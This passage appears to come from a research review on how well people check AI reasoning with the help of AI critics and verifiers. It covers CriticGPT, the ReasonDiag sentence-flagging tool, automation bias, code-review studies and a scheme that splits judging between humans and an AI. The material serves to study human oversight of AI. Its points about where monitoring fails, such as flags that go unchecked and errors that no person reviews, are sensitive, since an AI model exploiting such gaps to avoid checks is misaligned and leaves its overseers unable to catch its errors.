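In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors covered far more of the serious problems with CriticGPT's help than they did alone, but no more than CriticGPT did by itself. They helped mainly by removing false claims. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors, so they didn't catch some false claims. The paper acknowledges that people sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

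Other contractors preferred reviews people wrote with CriticGPT's help to unaided human reviews 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided human reviews 62.8% of the time. By this measure, adding a person to CriticGPT brought no detectable improvement.

Critiques can also show people which answers need a second look. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed that the answer had a substantial problem in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first group included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and contractors may have believed some of its false claims.

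On harder problems, however, critiques made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy, apparently because the critic couldn't find the bugs. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult contest problem, without running either one. The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about long traces.

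### Reported gains

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges summaries by o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps in each proof but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries made them considerably faster and better at finding errors. Dekoninck and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

The researchers checked for bias by comparing how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the summaries were introduced. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the summaries had caused no bias. But the judges had graded only several hundred proofs without summaries, so agreement could have risen by two or three percentage points without the difference being significant. The researchers also kept adjusting the mix of problems, which could have hidden a change in agreement.

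The same result does not support the judges' impression that they found more errors. If o4-mini had pointed them to many errors they would otherwise have missed, they should have agreed with it more often. Giving the judges summaries for a random half of the proofs would have tested both questions.

ReasonDiag, a tool built by Chen and colleagues, flags sentences in long traces. It links each checkable sentence to its premises, searches the web for evidence on factual claims, and translates the logic into formulas for a program that tests whether the conclusion follows. It also flags sentences when the evidence is missing or the model has skipped a small assumption.

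On the 13 long traces, ReasonDiag found 80% of the wrong sentences on average, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5, told to answer yes or no for each sentence, found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues prefer ReasonDiag's trade-off because people have to search the whole trace for a missed error, while a wrong flag adds only one more check. That makes sense if people reject the wrong flags, but ReasonDiag produces more than two of them for every right one.

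Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces. One of them, a mathematics student, started from the wrong answer in a 97-step trace and followed the flags back to the source of the error, a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

On average, the 16 users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. These ratings are the users' opinions, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many users found the errors. Nobody read the same traces as plain text for comparison. In a controlled study in *ExCritique* (2026), people identified more faulty AI explanations with a new tool than with a baseline tool, but they weren't asked to find the wrong steps within those explanations.

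### Accepting wrong flags and trusting silence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this bias has led people in fields such as aviation to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system didn't flag. Someone checking a trace could likewise accept a verifier's wrong flag or trust a step because the verifier didn't flag it.

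*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often wrong AI advice made medical experts abandon a correct judgment. The experts estimated the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample to judge whether it was above 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate and could change their own. In 560 assessments, wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgment 38 times, or about 7%, while good advice led them to correct a wrong one 29 times.

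The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates the danger of a wrong flag. Time pressure didn't change the rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The best evidence on the second mistake comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in programs of 75 to 528 lines and collected 72 reviews from 29 experienced developers. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a ChatGPT review, and others from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

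Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments and mostly looked at the places it had pointed to. They found more minor problems than unaided developers but no more serious ones. Even the complete list saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Accurate flags might save more time in a trace of several thousand tokens, where reading everything takes much longer.

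Checking only where a verifier points is risky if the verifier misses many errors. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers on 240 pull requests, but it raised only 10% of the problems they reported. About 40% of its additional comments pointed to real problems, so it was useful as a second reviewer but not for deciding what people could skip. Newer models miss far fewer problems, but the CRBugBench results showed that they still overlook some bugs that reviewers catch.

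People follow wrong advice less often if they have to decide before they see it, according to the research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. A reader could therefore mark the steps she doubts before looking at the verifier's flags. On a long trace, though, she would have to read every step, losing the time the flags were meant to save.

### Can a person and a verifier do better than the verifier alone?

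If a verifier is more accurate than the person reviewing its flags, that person may make the result worse by rejecting correct flags. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who consulted a language model were more accurate than the model itself.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a way to split the work between people and an AI that did better than the AI alone. The AI searched the web to judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict. If that share was 62% or less, people judged the sentence instead.

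| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI system | 87.7% |
| AI system, with people judging the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 doubtful sentences they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Judging by the last row of the table, the evidence raised people's accuracy on these sentences to about 85%.

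The evidence (search results and quotations) helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied too much on the AI. This suggests that a verifier should show readers the premises and calculations they need to judge a step, not only its verdict that the step is wrong. But as people became more practiced, the evidence stopped helping and the AI's assessments made them less accurate.

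These were single factual sentences, which people could look up one at a time. A step in a reasoning trace may depend on many earlier ones, so the evidence for it would be harder to show a reader.

The AI's verdict was final for the 1,638 sentences that the system did not send to people, and the accuracy figures imply that about 125 of those verdicts were wrong. People with evidence misjudged only about 40 of the doubtful sentences, so roughly three quarters of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no person had checked.
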